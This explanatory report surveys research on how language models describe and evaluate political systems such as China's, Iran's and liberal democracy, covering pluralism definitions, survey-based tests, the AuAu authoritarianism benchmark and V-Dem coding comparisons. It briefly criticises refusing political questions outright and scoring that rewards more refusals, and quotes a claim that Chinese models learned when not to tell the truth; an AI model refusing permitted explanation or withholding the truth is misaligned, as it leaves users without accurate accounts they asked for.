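# How language models represent and reason about political systems with other value frameworks

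## Political systems, value frameworks and what an accurate account of them is

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. Many of the political questions people ask them are about governments whose principles differ from those the model's developer trained it to express. For example, people ask why a cleric heads the Iranian state, how China chooses its leaders, and whether either country is a democracy. Research on how accurate the answers are draws on political science, survey research and AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend.

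In this report, a *political system* means the institutions that govern a country together with the doctrine that justifies them. A *value framework* is a connected set of judgments about what is good, who may rule and what people owe each other, from which someone can derive verdicts on particular cases. The people who hold a framework are its *adherents*. Many people live under a political system without holding the framework behind it, and this mismatch causes many of the problems discussed below.

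### Where a model's account of a regime comes from

Developers first pretrain a model on a vast collection of text, much of it from the web. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word that might follow, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the word that did follow more probable. Training thus lowers the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$, where $w_t$ is the word at position $t$. What the model can produce about Iran comes from regularities in news reports, encyclopedias, sermons, translated laws and forum arguments, in whatever proportions the collection contains them. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) points out that the cross-entropy objective pushes a model toward the speech of the population that wrote its training text, so more text from a population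 should improve the model's representation of it.

A pretrained model therefore contains several accounts of the same regime, and tends to continue a state newspaper article differently from a human rights report. Developers narrow this range in post-training by collecting people's judgments of which model answers are better and training the model further toward the preferred ones. In the process, the model picks up a usual tone, a habit of declining some requests, and a default position, which is the stance its answers show when nobody has asked it to adopt one. Sorensen and colleagues object that the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a model to an average preference and treats disagreement among people as noise. They also report what they call initial evidence that standard alignment procedures make the distribution of a model's answers match a population's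 less closely. That evidence comes from the models they had in 2024, which are now old.

Two more layers are added when the model is used. The first is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message. It is written by the operator, such as a school or company that builds a product on the model. A history-teaching service might instruct the model to explain each government in terms its supporters would recognise, while a news site might forbid it to offer opinions. The second layer is the user's question, including its wording and language. A poor answer about Tehran may come from sparse training text, a reluctance learned in training, an operator's instruction or a loaded question, and it is seldom possible to tell which from a single transcript. The answer may also be out of date. US and Israeli strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali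 Khamenei, on 28 February 2026, and his son Mojtaba took the post about a week later, as Hafezi and McDowall (2026) recount in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*. A model whose training text ends before then will name the wrong man unless it can look up the answer.

### Three doctrines about who may rule

China's government calls its system "whole-process people's democracy". Its State Council Information Office (2021) defends the system in a white paper, *China: Democracy That Works*. The central claim is that the people are masters of the country because the Communist Party leads it. The Office argues that Chinese reformers tried parliaments, party competition and a presidency after the revolution of 1911, that all of these failed, and that the Party then succeeded. It also argues that nobody can represent 1.4 billion people without strong central leadership.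 The Office treats democracy as a way to solve people's problems, so it considers elections only one element alongside consultation, decision-making, management and oversight. In its view, parties that compete for power end up serving the class or region that backs them, and divide society.

Iran's doctrine is the guardianship of the jurist, *velayat-e faqih*. Ruhollah Khomeini, the cleric who led the 1979 revolution, explains it in lectures that Iran Chamber publishes in translation as *velayat faqeeh*. He argues that only God may legislate. God's law covers taxes, punishment, war and trade and binds people until the end of time, so every age needs a government to carry it out. Shia Muslims of the Iranian school believe that the rightful ruler, the Twelfth Imam, has been in hiding since the ninth century. Khomeini holds that God has named no individual to govern in his absence, but that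 a ruler must still be just and know the law. A ruler without that knowledge would have to follow the jurists (*fuqaha*), so Khomeini concludes that the jurists are the true rulers and should hold the office openly. He compares the jurist to the guardian of a minor, who has a duty and gains no personal rank from it. He also criticizes republics, where he says self-described representatives of the majority pass whatever laws they like and impose them on everyone.

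Nobody has official authority to define liberal democracy. The American Declaration of Independence (1776) states that governments derive "their just powers from the consent of the governed", and Article 21 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) makes the will of the people the basis of government authority and calls for periodic and genuine elections. The central claim is that rulers hold power because free and equal citizens authorise them, not by natural or divine right, and that citizens can withdraw that authority at the next election. The liberal part of the doctrine adds protections that even a majority may not remove, including independent courts, free speech and the right to organise an opposition. Most tests of language models take their standards from this doctrine, often without justifying the choice, which is a reason to describe it as a doctrine with its own premises.

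### Four questions about any regime

An account of a political system can be right or wrong about four things.

1. **Institutions.** Who holds which office, who put them there, what can they do and who can stop them?
2. **Popular values.** What do the people who live under the system value, and in what proportions?
3. **Justification.** How do adherents defend the system?
4. **Implication.** What does the doctrine entail for a case its texts do not settle?

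Tests of models often use two datasets. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, asks country experts to rate political institutions for every year, then combines their ratings with a statistical model that allows for some experts being stricter than others. Researchers check models' answers about institutions against these ratings. For popular values, they use the World Values Survey, which has asked samples of ordinary people in dozens of countries about politics, religion, family and work since 1981. No comparable dataset exists for justification or implication, where the evidence has to come from doctrinal texts and adherents.

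Describing even a country's institutions accurately takes more than reading its constitution, as Iran shows. In the English text of Iran's constitution, Constitute Project's *Iran (Islamic Republic of) 1979 (rev. 1989)*, Article 6 requires the state to run public affairs according to public opinion expressed in elections, while Article 57 places the legislature, executive and judiciary under the Leader's supervision. A Guardian Council of twelve reviews every law. The Leader picks six of its members, who are jurists of Islamic law, and a majority of those six decides whether a law is compatible with Islam. The Council also supervises elections to the Assembly of Experts, the 88 clerics who can appoint, supervise and dismiss the Leader, according to Mint's *Mojtaba named Iran’s new Supreme Leader after wartime killing of Ali Khamenei*. The Leader therefore picks half of the council that supervises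 the election of the people who can dismiss him. An answer that mentions only the elections or only the Leader is misleading. The constitution also doesn't establish who is making decisions at a given time. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) describes a group of military, clerical and civilian figures who have led decisions since Khamenei was killed, and says it is unclear what power the new Leader has.

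Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment is also a good test of whether a model can work out what a doctrine implies, since a model can recite Khomeini's argument perfectly and still have nothing useful to say about this case. Khomeini wanted a ruler who surpassed everyone else in knowledge of the law. Khamenei never reached the rank of *mujtahid*, a jurist qualified to derive rulings for himself, according to CNN's *Iran names slain supreme leader’s son as successor* (2026), and many loyalists consider that rank essential. The choice looks hard to defend on Khomeini's premises alone. A defender could answer that Article 5 also asks for courage, administrative ability and awareness of the times, and that an assembly of clerics is the proper judge of who counts as a jurist. *Unseen for nine months* (Stephen N R, 2026) reported that clerics in Qom granted him the standing of *marja*, a senior authority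 whom believers follow, nine months into his absence from public view. That gave him the credentials after the fact, but it doesn't settle whether the doctrine permitted his appointment in March.

### "Is China a democracy?"

China's political institutions are less disputed than whether to call the country a democracy. According to China's State Council Information Office, voters directly elect deputies to the people's congresses of townships and counties, and each congress above that level gets its members from the one below. Eight other parties exist, but all accept Communist Party leadership, and the Office writes that "there are no opposition parties". The congresses also enable the Party to place the people it recommends in state leadership posts through statutory procedures. V-Dem classifies China as a closed autocracy, a country without multiparty elections for the chief executive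 or the legislature. By that definition, China is not a democracy. V-Dem's core measure follows the political scientist Robert Dahl, who put contested elections at the centre of democracy, while the Office rejects measuring every country against a single yardstick. A model can state the institutional facts without qualification, but it ought to name the definition it is using when it says whether China is a democracy.

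What Chinese citizens think has to be learned from surveys. The Office cites unnamed surveys in which public satisfaction with the government has stayed above 90 percent for many years. Even if that figure were well documented, it would measure satisfaction, not whether people believe the country is democratic or want it to be. The World Values Survey has separate questions on how important it is to respondents to live in a democracy and how democratically their own country is governed. It also covers what they consider essential to democracy, and the items listed include free elections, state aid for the unemployed and obedience to rulers. A respondent can therefore sincerely call China democratic and mean something V-Dem does not measure. Some respondents may also withhold criticism from an interviewer. An accurate account reports the proportion who gave each answer and how uncertain those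 figures are, rather than a single yes or no.

An adherent of the official doctrine says that China is a democracy. The Office's criteria for a democratic system include orderly succession of leaders, fair competition for entry to government, the public's ability to voice its demands, and effective restraint on power. It grants that people need the vote but ranks the right to take part extensively above it, just as it ranks kept promises above campaign promises. "China calls itself democratic to disguise one-party rule" is a critic's explanation. Whatever its merits, it is not an accurate account of the justification, because no adherent would accept it as their own view (the standard behind the Ideological Turing Test). An accurately described justification can still be unsound. The Office wants a country's own people to judge whether it is democratic, and the obvious objection is that people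 in China have no way to return a negative verdict. The Office's likely reply would point to consultation and complaint channels, such as an online message board for officials that has handled nearly 2.8 million requests, suggestions and complaints since 2006. People can use those channels to get a policy changed but not to replace the governing party, and the liberal democrat and the Office disagree about whether popular rule requires a way to do that.

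Suppose a Chinese city asked to elect its mayor by direct vote. The doctrine leaves room for this, later if not now, because the Office presents electoral rules as fitted to the country's stage of development and open to revision. Its example is that urban residents had eight times the representation of rural residents in 1953, four times in 1995, and equal representation by 2010. The doctrine does not allow a candidate whose party rejects Communist leadership, because the Office regards that leadership as the guarantee of the whole system. A model that took the doctrine for simple hostility to voting would predict refusal in both cases, and would be right about the opposition candidate for the wrong reason.

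Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, measured how far models can get with such shortcuts, using institutions with long records of decisions. They gave ten models 1,000 fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights and estimated how heavily the court and each model weighted 45 features of a case. They then compared each model's weights with the court's on a scale from −1 (opposed) to 1 (identical in pattern). Without guidance, the models scored between −0.21 and 0.84. Models whose weights were closer to the court's also tended to reach more correct verdicts. This link was unreliable on German consumer credit decisions. One model approved 5.5 percent of applicants and another 68 percent, yet their accuracy was 52.5 and 48.3 percent, both close to chance. Judged by accuracy alone, these two very different policies would have looked similar. A test of implication therefore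 needs many cases, including some where the doctrine and the shortcut give different results.

### Three kinds of pluralism

When a question has several defensible answers, a developer has to decide what a model's reply should contain. Sorensen and colleagues defined three ways a model can do justice to people who disagree, none of which is the same as favouring no side.

*Overton pluralism* takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. For a question $x$, let $W(x)$ be the set of all reasonable answers, where a reasonable answer is one that has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it or that significant swaths of the population would agree with. A reply is Overton-pluralistic if it covers everything in $W(x)$. The definition distinguishes these from correct answers, which someone can verify conclusively or an overwhelming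 majority of people across backgrounds accept. For example, it is correct that Chinese voters do not directly elect national deputies. Presenting this as one view among several would create false balance, a risk Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. Overton pluralism applies mostly to questions of justification, where a reply can present the Office's case alongside its critics'. It applies to questions about institutions only where the evidence is unsettled, as with the real power of Iran's new Leader. The definition is harder to apply to foreign regimes because it doesn't specify whose population counts. A view that is common in Chinese cities may have almost no support among the American raters who judge a model's answers.

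*Steerable pluralism* means that a model, when given a question $x$ and asked to answer from a perspective $a$, should produce an answer that is consistent with $a$ or follows from it. This covers both justification and implication. If asked to reason from the white paper, a model should answer that China is a democracy, give the Office's reasons, and then work out what they mean for the mayor. A user who specifies $a$ narrowly, as "the position of the 2021 white paper", determines most of the answers, while "the view of a Chinese citizen" determines very few. A model that gives one confident view for all Chinese citizens is stereotyping, because it makes group membership predict opinion more strongly than it does among real people.

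*Distributional pluralism* applies to many answers taken together, and it bears on popular values. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the condition as

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g),$$

where $P_M$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, $P_H$ is the share of people who give it, and $g$ is the group in question. If 60 percent of a country's respondents choose an option, the model should choose it about 60 percent of the time when it stands in for that country. The choice of $g$ can hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80 percent choose an option and one in which 20 percent do. A model that swaps the two groups matches the national figure of 50 percent exactly and misses each group by 60 points. A model could in the same way reproduce a Chinese or Iranian average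 while getting the young and the old backwards.

The three kinds of pluralism have received uneven attention. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that stated both a pluralistic goal and a measured human population to judge it by. In the country or region category, they counted ten entries for distributional pluralism, seven for steerable and none for Overton. They placed four Overton papers under whole populations, a category that can include a representative sample from a single country. The gap is therefore narrow. Their search, which they do not present as a census of the field, found no eligible paper that used country or region as an explicit condition or comparison when testing whether a model covers the range of views people hold.

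## Describing a value system, endorsing it and behaving safely

Suppose a student asks a language model why a cleric heads the Iranian state. A reader can judge whether the reply is accurate, whether it endorses the doctrine that jurists should rule, and whether it is safe. A reply endorses a claim if it presents the claim as correct in the model's own voice. For example, "jurists should rule" endorses the doctrine, while "Khomeini held that jurists should rule" attributes it to him. A reply is safe if it would not foreseeably hurt the reader or anyone it concerns.

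The table crosses accuracy with safety and gives a possible answer in each cell.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Explains that, in Khomeini's argument, jurists should rule because they know God's law best. Adds that the Leader has indirect influence over who can dismiss him. | Gives the same explanation, then uses its terms to write a threatening letter to a named student who has criticised the Leader. |
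| Inaccurate | "I can't discuss political topics." Or: "Iran's clerics seized power and have never offered a reason for holding it." | Tells a journalist in Tehran that the constitution protects the press, so publishing an insult to the Leader carries no risk. |

The refusal contains no false sentence, but it belongs in the lower row because the student asked for an account and got none. A developer that measured only harm would give the refusal the highest score, and could improve its results by making the model refuse more often. In the journalist's case the error itself creates the danger, so safety sometimes requires accuracy. Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024) make a similar but more general claim. They distinguish weak value alignment from strong value alignment, which requires a system to understand people's intentions and reason about what their actions will cause. They argue that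 a model without these abilities can't recognise situations that put human values at risk. If they are right, a model that has merely learned to avoid certain phrases about Iran will be safe only in situations that resemble its training.

Endorsement is separate from both the rows and the columns. A model can call clerical rule the best form of government and still summarize Khomeini's lectures without error, and a debating club could use that text without hurting anyone. Whether endorsement is itself a harm depends on how much it changes people's views, and there is evidence that it can change them. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026) quotes The Economist on an experiment by Jillian Fisher and colleagues, in which American Democrats who talked to a model with a Republican slant became much more likely to take Republican positions. Republicans who talked to a model with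 a Democratic slant moved toward Democratic positions. The effect was largest when people had not been told about the slant. But this is also a reason to worry about a model that endorses liberal democracy, unless there is a further argument about which views do damage.

### What endorsement means for a model

It is less clear what a questionnaire answer reveals about a language model than about a person, because a person usually had some opinion before being asked, while a model's answer comes from a probability distribution that depends on every word of the prompt. Paul Röttger and colleagues made this a central problem for the field in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), a study of a popular online quiz that places people on a political map. They showed that the way researchers put the questions, for instance as multiple choice, significantly changes what models answer.

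Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, measured how much prompting and decoding choices affect the match between models' survey answers and people's. He gave four small models 143 questions from the World Values Survey and compared their answers with those of people in several countries. The models either gave only a number or wrote out their reasoning first. He also varied how each model picked its words. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable next word, while *sampling* draws a word at random according to the probabilities. To measure distance, he put the average human and average model answers to each question on a scale from 0 to 1, then averaged the squared differences over all the questions. On this measure, Americans and Britons are 0.009 apart, while Germans and Iranians, the most distant pair, are 0.069 apart.

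When Libovický had a model from the French company Mistral reason first and sampled its answers, its distance from Americans was 0.022, about the same as another Western country's. With the same model and reasoning prompt but greedy decoding, the distance was 0.188, more than two and a half times the gap between Germans and Iranians. A researcher who tried only one of these settings could report either that the model shares American values or that it is further from them than any nation in the comparison, depending on which setting they used.

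Libovický also checked whether the models' answers to different questions correlate the way people's do. For example, someone who wants religion to play a stronger role in society may also be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. He treated each run of the questionnaire as one respondent, correlated every question with every other, and compared the resulting pattern with the human one. Pairs of countries differ by 0.64 to 0.95 on this measure, while the Mistral setting that had closely matched American averages differed from the American pattern by 1.62. This is a serious problem for the claim that a model holds a value framework, since a framework is a connected set of judgments. The four models are old, and the size of these effects may differ in current ones, but evaluators still have to choose a prompt, a decoding method and a language. Han and Liu found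 that answers to 260 survey items in English and two forms of written Chinese clustered more by language than by model.

Some researchers study models' choices instead of their opinions. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* makes each model choose between two people, companies or countries, over thousands of pairs, and turns the choices into a ranking. The Center describes the ranking as the model's own preferences, not as facts about the countries. A consistent ranking would be some evidence of a lasting preference. But a forced choice prevents the model from answering "it depends on the purpose", which is often the best answer.

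I would be reasonable to conclude that models have no political positions at all, but that goes too far.

Reading a single answer is usually enough to tell whether it endorses a claim. A model's default position is a frequency over many answers, and it means little unless the researcher also reports the format, the language and the number of samples. Even one follow-up question can change whether a chatbot takes a side. Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026) describes asking five chatbots how worrying the Italian politician Giorgia Meloni's ties to post-fascism are. All five summarised the debate and took no side. When then asked whether she should renounce that past for good, only Mistral's chatbot gave a firm yes.

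### Default positions in 2026

The Economist tested models' current default values in *AI models' values are very different from most people's* (2026). It asked 25 models World Values Survey questions in English and placed the models on a map that researchers use to compare countries. One axis runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values such as personal freedom and tolerance of minorities.

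According to Il Post, all the models landed in the self-expression half except Talkie, whose developers used only text from before 1931. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash were further toward self-expression than Sweden. Even Talkie was less traditional than the countries of Latin America and Africa. Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence* adds that DeepSeek was the most secular model and that the GPT models were more secular than Japan, the most secular country. The models' answers were often more extreme than those of the average respondent in every country surveyed. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) cites earlier work that found a similar pattern, with models expressing the values of Western populations more than those of any other.

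A model's position on this map is weak evidence of whether it endorses one-party rule or clerical rule. A secular answer about God is equally compatible with the Chinese white paper and Swedish social democracy. Newstream reports that DeepSeek and Qwen declined to call Taiwan an independent state, and so did Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. Yet the Chinese models mostly gave progressive answers on abortion, same-sex marriage and American gun control. A model's defaults can thus match the Chinese government's position on one question and Swedish social democracy on another. A model can also decline to take a side by default, which a questionnaire that accepts only numbers cannot record. According to Why Evolution Is True, Claude did this when asked whether schools should teach that gender identity can differ from biological sex, setting out the arguments instead.

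### How AuAu measures authoritarian attitudes

*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tests attitudes to political authority more directly. It starts from *right-wing authoritarianism*, a concept the psychologist Bob Altemeyer developed to describe an attitude to authority, not support for conservative parties. This attitude has three components. *Aggression* is support for harming people when a proper authority approves, *submission* is a general willingness to believe and obey authorities, and *conventionalism* is a strong commitment to a society's traditional norms.

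The 17 models come from China, the European Union, Russia and the United States, and all were tested in English. Four of them are successive training stages of one model, Olmo 3, so there are 14 finished models. Each model took four tests, one of which used realistic prompts. The last column shows how well a model's results on the other three tests tracked its results on that one.

| Test | What the model does | Who scores it | Correlation with realistic results |
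|---|---|---|---|
| Closed questionnaires | Picks a level of agreement with each statement in 15 psychometric instruments | Nobody needs to: the choice is the score | 0.01 |
| Open questionnaires | Reasons in writing about the same statements | Three LLM judges | 0.65 |
| Vignettes | Chooses one of five actions in each of 120 scenarios | Nobody needs to | 0.56 |
| Realistic prompts | Carries out 1,000 writing tasks on political issues | One LLM judge | |

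The main result is the *authoritarian response rate*, the share of answers that agree with an authoritarian statement or reject its opposite, regardless of how strongly. For the vignettes, Einwiller and colleagues built ten scenarios around each of the 12 statements in one questionnaire. For the open questionnaires, they used judges from Google, DeepSeek and the Middle Eastern Falcon project, and counted an answer as authoritarian only if all three agreed. They did this to limit the cultural bias of any single judge, but the method misses many authoritarian answers.

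To correct for this, they estimated the true rate from the judges' known errors. Let $p$ be the true share of authoritarian answers and $\hat p$ the share the judges flag. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of authoritarian answers that the judges catch, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other answers that they flag by mistake. The flagged answers are a mixture of the two, so $\hat p = \text{TPR}\cdot p + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-p)$. Solving for $p$ gives

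$$p = \frac{\hat p - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

On 200 human-annotated answers, the judges had a true positive rate of 0.38 and a false positive rate of 0.03. If they flag 10 percent of a model's answers, the estimated share of authoritarian answers is $(0.10 - 0.03)/(0.38 - 0.03) = 0.20$, or 20 percent. Out of 1,000 answers, 200 would be authoritarian. The judges would correctly flag 76 of those and wrongly flag 24 of the other 800, for a total of 100.

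The correction is mathematically sound, but it magnifies uncertainty because each extra percentage point of flagged answers adds almost three points to the estimate. GigaChat, a Russian model, has an estimated rate of 79 percent on the open questionnaires, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 52 to 100. The formula also assumes that the judges make errors at the same rates on every model. If they recognise authoritarian reasoning more easily in GigaChat's blunt answers than in another model's polite ones, the comparison between the two models is biased.

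### The gap between questionnaires and realistic writing

The estimated rates ran from 15 to 79 percent on the open questionnaires and from about 1 to 7.7 percent on the realistic prompts. GigaChat, Grok 4.1 Fast and the European model EuroLLM had the highest rates, and the developer's country did not predict the results.

Einwiller and colleagues consider two explanations for the gap. The first is that realistic tasks may offer fewer openings for an authoritarian opinion, although the rates did not change consistently when they looked only at riskier tasks. The second is that developers may have trained their models to avoid such opinions in ordinary use. Olmo 3 gives little support to this second explanation, since its rate on realistic tasks was already low before any post-training.

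The questionnaires may explain part of this result. Agreement with some statements counts toward the authoritarian rate even though they have little to do with obedience, for example that one finishes what one starts, that one wants a peaceful life, or that there is much to do and little time. Psychologists chose these statements for what agreement with them indicates in people, but the models' answers did not fit the factor structures established for people. Several of the questionnaires also had unsatisfactory internal consistency, including the one behind the 120 vignettes. Some of the signs printed beside the statements look wrong too. For instance, the view that children should learn independence rather than obedience has the plus sign that otherwise marks authoritarian statements. This may be a slip in the printed list, but if the scoring followed it, some liberal answers counted as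 authoritarian.

How authoritarian the models appear also depends on the reference point. A model answering at random would score 44.7 percent on the closed questionnaires. Einwiller and colleagues instead compare models with zero, because they hold that a non-authoritarian respondent would reject every authoritarian statement. By that standard, all the models show substantial authoritarian tendencies. But the standard is demanding, because the list of statements includes wanting a peaceful life, which non-authoritarian respondents could also endorse.

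The correlations in the table are a better guide to how well the questionnaires predict behavior. The closed version, the cheapest and most common kind of test, did not predict which models would produce authoritarian text in realistic use. The open version did better, with a correlation of 0.65, but with only 14 models the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.91. Most of the models were small or inexpensive versions that their developers have since replaced, so the rates are not a ranking of current products.

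David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (2026), that models generally favour democratic values. As Einwiller and colleagues describe it, the study combined three measures. The first was the F-scale, a 1950 questionnaire that psychologists later criticised and largely replaced, and which is also one of AuAu's 15 instruments. The second was how favourably models rate world leaders, and the third was whom they name as role models. Einwiller and colleagues object that the last two capture associations with political figures, not authoritarian behaviour. The role-model measure is also hard to interpret because a model that says many Iranians look up to Khomeini may be accurately reporting what people value. The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since a model that rejects four out of five authoritarian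 statements favours democracy overall but still has an authoritarian response rate of 20 percent.

### Would a faithful exposition count as a fault?

The realistic prompts come closest to how people use models, so it matters what counts against a model there. A typical task is to write a policy statement about Saudi Arabia's politics, and none of the prompts requires a particular viewpoint. Einwiller and colleagues trained the judge, a version of Google's Gemma 4, on responses they had annotated. The judge counts a component of authoritarianism as present if the response expresses it, openly or implicitly, "without sufficient critical assessment".

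The accurate and safe answer about Iran in the first table sets out Khomeini's case for submission to jurists and for traditional religious law without rebutting it. Under a literal reading of the rule, this is a fault, because the answer attributes every claim to Khomeini but criticizes none of them. An answer that garbled his argument and then attacked the garbled version would pass. Einwiller and colleagues also describe the judge's task as deciding whether a response endorses authoritarian viewpoints, and the faithful answer is fine on that description. The two descriptions therefore give different verdicts on the kind of text a student of Iranian politics needs.

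They would probably reply that their prompts don't ask the model to explain a doctrine. Someone who requests a policy statement on Saudi Arabia has not asked what supporters of the monarchy believe, so a text that treats obedience to the king as self-evident promotes a view the user didn't request. Readers can absorb such assumptions even when the model doesn't state them outright. If the judge treated plain description as endorsement, the estimates would probably be well above 7.7 percent.

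This is a good defence of the benchmark as they used it, but it doesn't apply when a teacher asks for Khomeini's case as a seminary student would make it, because adding a critical assessment would depart from the instructions. The low rates don't resolve this either, since they may only show that few of the 1,000 prompts led to an exposition. A direct check would be to give the judge historians' summaries of authoritarian doctrines, clearly attributed and free of criticism, and count how many it flags. Non-Western annotators would also help. Einwiller and colleagues acknowledge that their few annotators share a Western background, and a reader in Riyadh might well disagree with one in Passau about how much criticism is "sufficient".

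### Does learning to reject a view damage the ability to explain it?

The judging rule would have larger consequences if a developer used it to train a model. A critic could then argue that training a model to reject a doctrine makes it worse at explaining that doctrine. This argument depends on three premises.

1. Training a model to reject a view makes it less likely to produce the sentences in which adherents defend it.
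2. A good explanation of the view needs those sentences.
3. The model can't suppress the sentences in its own voice and still produce them when someone asks what adherents think.

The first premise is plausible for training that aims at rejection, but ordinary post-training doesn't always teach rejection. Olmo 3's developers have released copies of the model from successive stages, which can be compared. On the open questionnaires, its authoritarian response rate was 25 percent before post-training, 43 percent after the first stage and 31 percent at the end, but the intervals are wide enough to be consistent with no change. On the closed questionnaires, every later stage scored higher than the original. Olmo's post-training therefore did not teach it to reject authoritarian statements in general.

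The second premise is right about content, because nobody can explain Khomeini without describing how he argues from God's law to government by those who know it. But a model can attribute that argument to him, as historians routinely do with arguments they reject. A developer could reward attributed exposition and discourage endorsement, and this would encourage the model to keep the sentences that state his argument. The premise causes trouble when human raters or an LLM judge penalise those sentences regardless of attribution, as AuAu's rule would if read literally.

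The third premise is the weakest. Einwiller and colleagues found that operator instructions changed most models' results, so these models could still express authoritarian views even though they usually don't. The Economist, as quoted by Il Post, similarly concludes that Chinese models have learned the truth but also when not to tell it. In both cases, training seems to have affected when models produce certain content more than whether they can.

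Neither observation shows that a model can explain a doctrine equally well after being trained to reject it. A model could produce authoritarian rhetoric on request and still misunderstand Khomeini, for example by attributing to him a generic argument about order and strong leadership when his argument is about who knows God's law. To test this, researchers would have to train a model to reject the doctrine, ask the versions from before and after to explain it, and have people who hold the doctrine rate both explanations. Olmo's stages don't provide this test because nobody trained them for that purpose.

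The general claim is therefore unproven, and the evidence so far leans against it. A narrower claim is more likely to be true: penalising a model for explaining a value system without criticising it makes its default explanation worse, but users can still get a good explanation if they explicitly ask for the adherents' own case. The student in the opening example would get the worse explanation because they asked a plain question.

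## How accurately models describe a country's institutions

Researchers test how well language models describe a country's courts, parties and press by giving the models questionnaires written for human experts and measuring how far their answers differ from the experts'. Most of this work uses V-Dem.

### From several experts to one score

V-Dem's experts choose from a fixed set of answers. On media bias against the opposition, for example, 0 means the media cover only the official party or there is no opposition to cover, and 4 means they cover all newsworthy parties more or less impartially. About six experts typically rate each indicator for each country.

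To allow for some experts being stricter than others, V-Dem uses item response theory, a family of statistical methods best known from exam scoring. In simplified form, the method treats the country's true level as an unknown number $z$. Expert $r$ perceives $z$ plus some error $e_r$, and reports level $k$ when

$$\tau_{r,k} < z + e_r \le \tau_{r,k+1},$$

where the $\tau$ values are that expert's personal cut-offs between levels. Suppose $z$ is 1.0 and nobody makes an error. An expert who switches from level 2 to level 3 at 0.8 reports 3, while a stricter colleague who switches at 1.2 reports 2. By comparing experts' ratings across many cases, the method estimates each person's cut-offs and typical error, then finds the values of $z$ that best fit all the ratings. V-Dem publishes the result on the original scale, with an upper and a lower bound.

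The bounds are far apart where experts still disagree after this correction. Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, use the distance between them to measure how hard a country is to judge. In an earlier draft's analysis of the experts' raw scores, the average standard deviation was about 0.25 for Switzerland and Denmark and about 1.25 for Rwanda and Libya. Experts disagreed more about poorer and less democratic countries, so the benchmark is least reliable for many of the political systems this report covers.

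### Asking a model the same questions

A typical prompt includes a V-Dem question, such as whether a country has academic freedom, and the wording of each level. The model has to give the country's score for 2023 without any documents, so it relies on what it learned in training.

Weidmann and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B about 53 indicators for 171 countries, a total of 9,063 questions. This cost less than €150, whereas human experts would probably have cost tens of thousands. They left out factual questions, such as when a country introduced universal suffrage, because they wanted to test judgement, so their results don't show whether a model knows who appoints Iran's Guardian Council. GPT-4o declined five questions and Llama left 129 unanswered, or 1.4 percent.

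For each country, they correlated the model's scores with V-Dem's across the indicators. The average correlation was 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Llama, which they call modestly strong. These figures are hard to interpret because some indicators score high almost everywhere, so a model that gave every country the world average for each indicator would also get a positive correlation. Correlation also ignores constant errors, so a model that rated everything exactly one level too high would still get a correlation of 1.

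Weidmann and colleagues also averaged the difference between each model's scores and those of V-Dem's experts, to see whether the model tended to rate countries higher or lower than the experts did. GPT-4o's scores were on average 0.28 of a level lower, and it rated about 80 percent of countries below the experts' scores. Llama's were on average 0.5 of a level higher, and it rated 97 percent of countries above the experts' scores. The researchers call these tendencies "attitudes", though the evidence shows only that each model deviates in a consistent direction. They also avoid the word "error", since nobody knows the true value.

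GPT-4o and Llama both matched the experts' ratings almost perfectly in countries where the experts agreed with each other, and less closely where they disagreed. Part of Llama's success may be a ceiling effect, because an optimistic model like Llama has little room to overrate a rich democracy that already scores near the top. A ceiling effect can't explain why GPT-4o also did well in these countries, since it had plenty of room to underrate them.

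In two countries where models did badly, Weidmann and colleagues found errors even on things that are easy to observe, like party bans, as well as on harder ones, like how social class affects political power. In El Salvador, Llama was far off on both kinds of indicator. In Niger, GPT-4o was too pessimistic about everything. The army overthrew Niger's elected president in July 2023, which may explain some of this error, because a model that rates only the junta will differ on many indicators from an expert who rates the whole year. A user who asks about "Niger in 2023" could also get an answer that describes only the junta.

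### Newer models

In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) repeated the test in September 2026 with three newer models. They also rescored the original answers from GPT-4o and Llama. The newer models were GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model; Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run; and JEV, from the company TypeSafe, which returns a probability for each answer in a fixed list instead of writing text. V-Dem had a score for 9,041 of the 9,063 country-indicator pairs.

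| Model | Average correlation | Average difference from V-Dem | Exact match | Within one level | Exact match where V-Dem's score changed from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 0.68 | −0.16 | 54% | 92% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.63 | −0.09 | 52% | 91% | 38% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.59 | −0.17 | 51% | 89% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | −0.28 | 49% | 90% | 36% |
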